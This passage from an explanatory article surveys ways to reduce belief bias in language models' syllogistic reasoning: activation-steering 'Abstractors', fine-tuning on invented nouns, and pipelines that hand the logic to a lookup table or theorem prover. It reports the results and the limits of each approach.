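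| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 88.1 | 96.1 |

On syllogisms, Abstractors and fine-tuning both nearly eliminate the problem, while step-by-step prompting hardly helps Mistral. The comparison is slightly uneven because the figures for fine-tuning and step-by-step prompting come from one of three data splits, while those for the Abstractors are averages over all three.

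As with K-CAST, the method itself may do some of the reasoning. During training, each Abstractor learns to move valid arguments toward lettered ones that the model had correctly called valid, and away from invalid ones, so it learns to tell valid from invalid arguments itself. The results suggest that this matters, because all six models did better on worded syllogisms with the Abstractors than on the lettered versions without them. If the method only removed the influence of the nouns, the worded scores should have been at most about as high as the lettered ones.

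The Abstractors carried over to other languages, which makes it unlikely that they rely on particular English words. After training only on English, they raised the average score for six models from 47.8 to 85.6 in languages such as French, Russian and Chinese. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, where the models are weaker, the average rose from 52.0 to 68.4.

The Abstractors have not been shown to help with longer arguments. Maraia and colleagues used syllogisms in 24 logical forms, and they acknowledge that the results may not extend to reasoning with more steps. They also ran the steered models on a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores fell even in formal logic, though less there and in algebra than in factual subjects such as geography. A user can switch the Abstractors off for other tasks, but like all steering methods, they require access to the model's activations, which companies with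 closed models do not provide.

### Training without familiar nouns

Fine-tuning on ordinary syllogisms may teach a model only to recognize a few common forms. If most of the valid training examples also have true conclusions, training could even strengthen the model's bias toward believable conclusions.

Replacing the nouns in the training problems with placeholders removes that danger. A model cannot use the truth of "all wugs are feps" to predict whether an argument is valid, so the argument's form is the only reliable clue. Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi fine-tuned models on syllogisms with invented words in 2024. According to a summary by Valentino and colleagues, this improved accuracy but did not completely remove the effect of believability. That is probably because placeholders train a model on arguments whose content is neither believable nor unbelievable, which gives it no practice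 in ignoring believability when the nouns are real.

Mixing in swapped problems would provide that practice, as long as an absurd conclusion was not itself a clue to validity.

After successful fine-tuning, the model does the reasoning without a helper. But fine-tuning requires a training run and may damage the model's other abilities. It may also change the model less than one would expect from the scores. Kim and colleagues examined a copy of GPT-2 Medium that other researchers had fine-tuned on argumentative texts and found that its activation patterns were nearly the same as the original's.

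### Leaving the logic to a program

The highest scores in the 2026 SemEval contest came from systems in which a program made the final decision. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument as three short sentences about A, B and C, such as "All B are A". A program then identified the type of each sentence and the position of the shared term, and looked up the combination in a list of the 24 valid forms out of 256 possible ones.

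This system judged validity correctly on every problem in two subtasks, one in English and one in 12 languages. For the multilingual problems, the team had Gemini translate words such as "all" and "are" into English but leave the nouns in the original language. Without that step, accuracy was 96.9%.

When Gemini judged the arguments directly, it got 98.4% right in English and 96.9% in the multilingual subtask, so the program corrected only a few answers. With irrelevant premises added to the multilingual problems, the complete system's accuracy fell to 90.6%. Some of its errors occurred because Gemini included an irrelevant sentence in the rewritten argument, so no lookup could give a reliable answer.

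The program's effect is much clearer with a weak model. Kartáč and colleagues used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to translate syllogisms into first-order logic, and the theorem prover Prover9 to decide whether they were valid. They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Who translates | Who decides | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Prover9 | 95.8 | 2.3 |
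| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B | 79.2 | 20.2 |
| No translation | Qwen3 4B | 84.2 | 14.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the prover. The model did slightly worse with its own formulas than with the original English, so translation alone did not help it reason. The formulas used the real nouns as predicate names, which may be why the content still affected the model's answers.

A prover can reach the wrong decision if an argument is translated incorrectly. Akinfaderin and Diallo combined the votes of five pairings of models and prompts, and consulted the solver Z3 only when the vote was three to two. This raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%. Z3 overruled the majority 30 times and was right 19 times. In the other 11 cases, it rejected a valid argument because a model had mistranslated it. For example, one model translated "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as a statement that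 no humans are made of glass. Eight of the 11 arguments had unbelievable conclusions, so beliefs may also affect the translation, though 11 cases are too few to be sure.

These systems are useful for getting correct answers, but their scores measure how well the model translates. A tester who wants to assess the model's reasoning also has to report its unaided score.

The lookup method cannot handle most of FOLIO, because a list of two-premise forms has no entry for a problem with seven premises or an "either ... or". A prover can, but only if the translation is well formed and uses predicates consistently, and language models often get one of these wrong. Even with a perfect translation, a prover would get a problem wrong if its label depends on unstated knowledge, as in the problem about Harry and "Walden". It would get both the default and swapped versions wrong, so the problem would not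 add to the gap.
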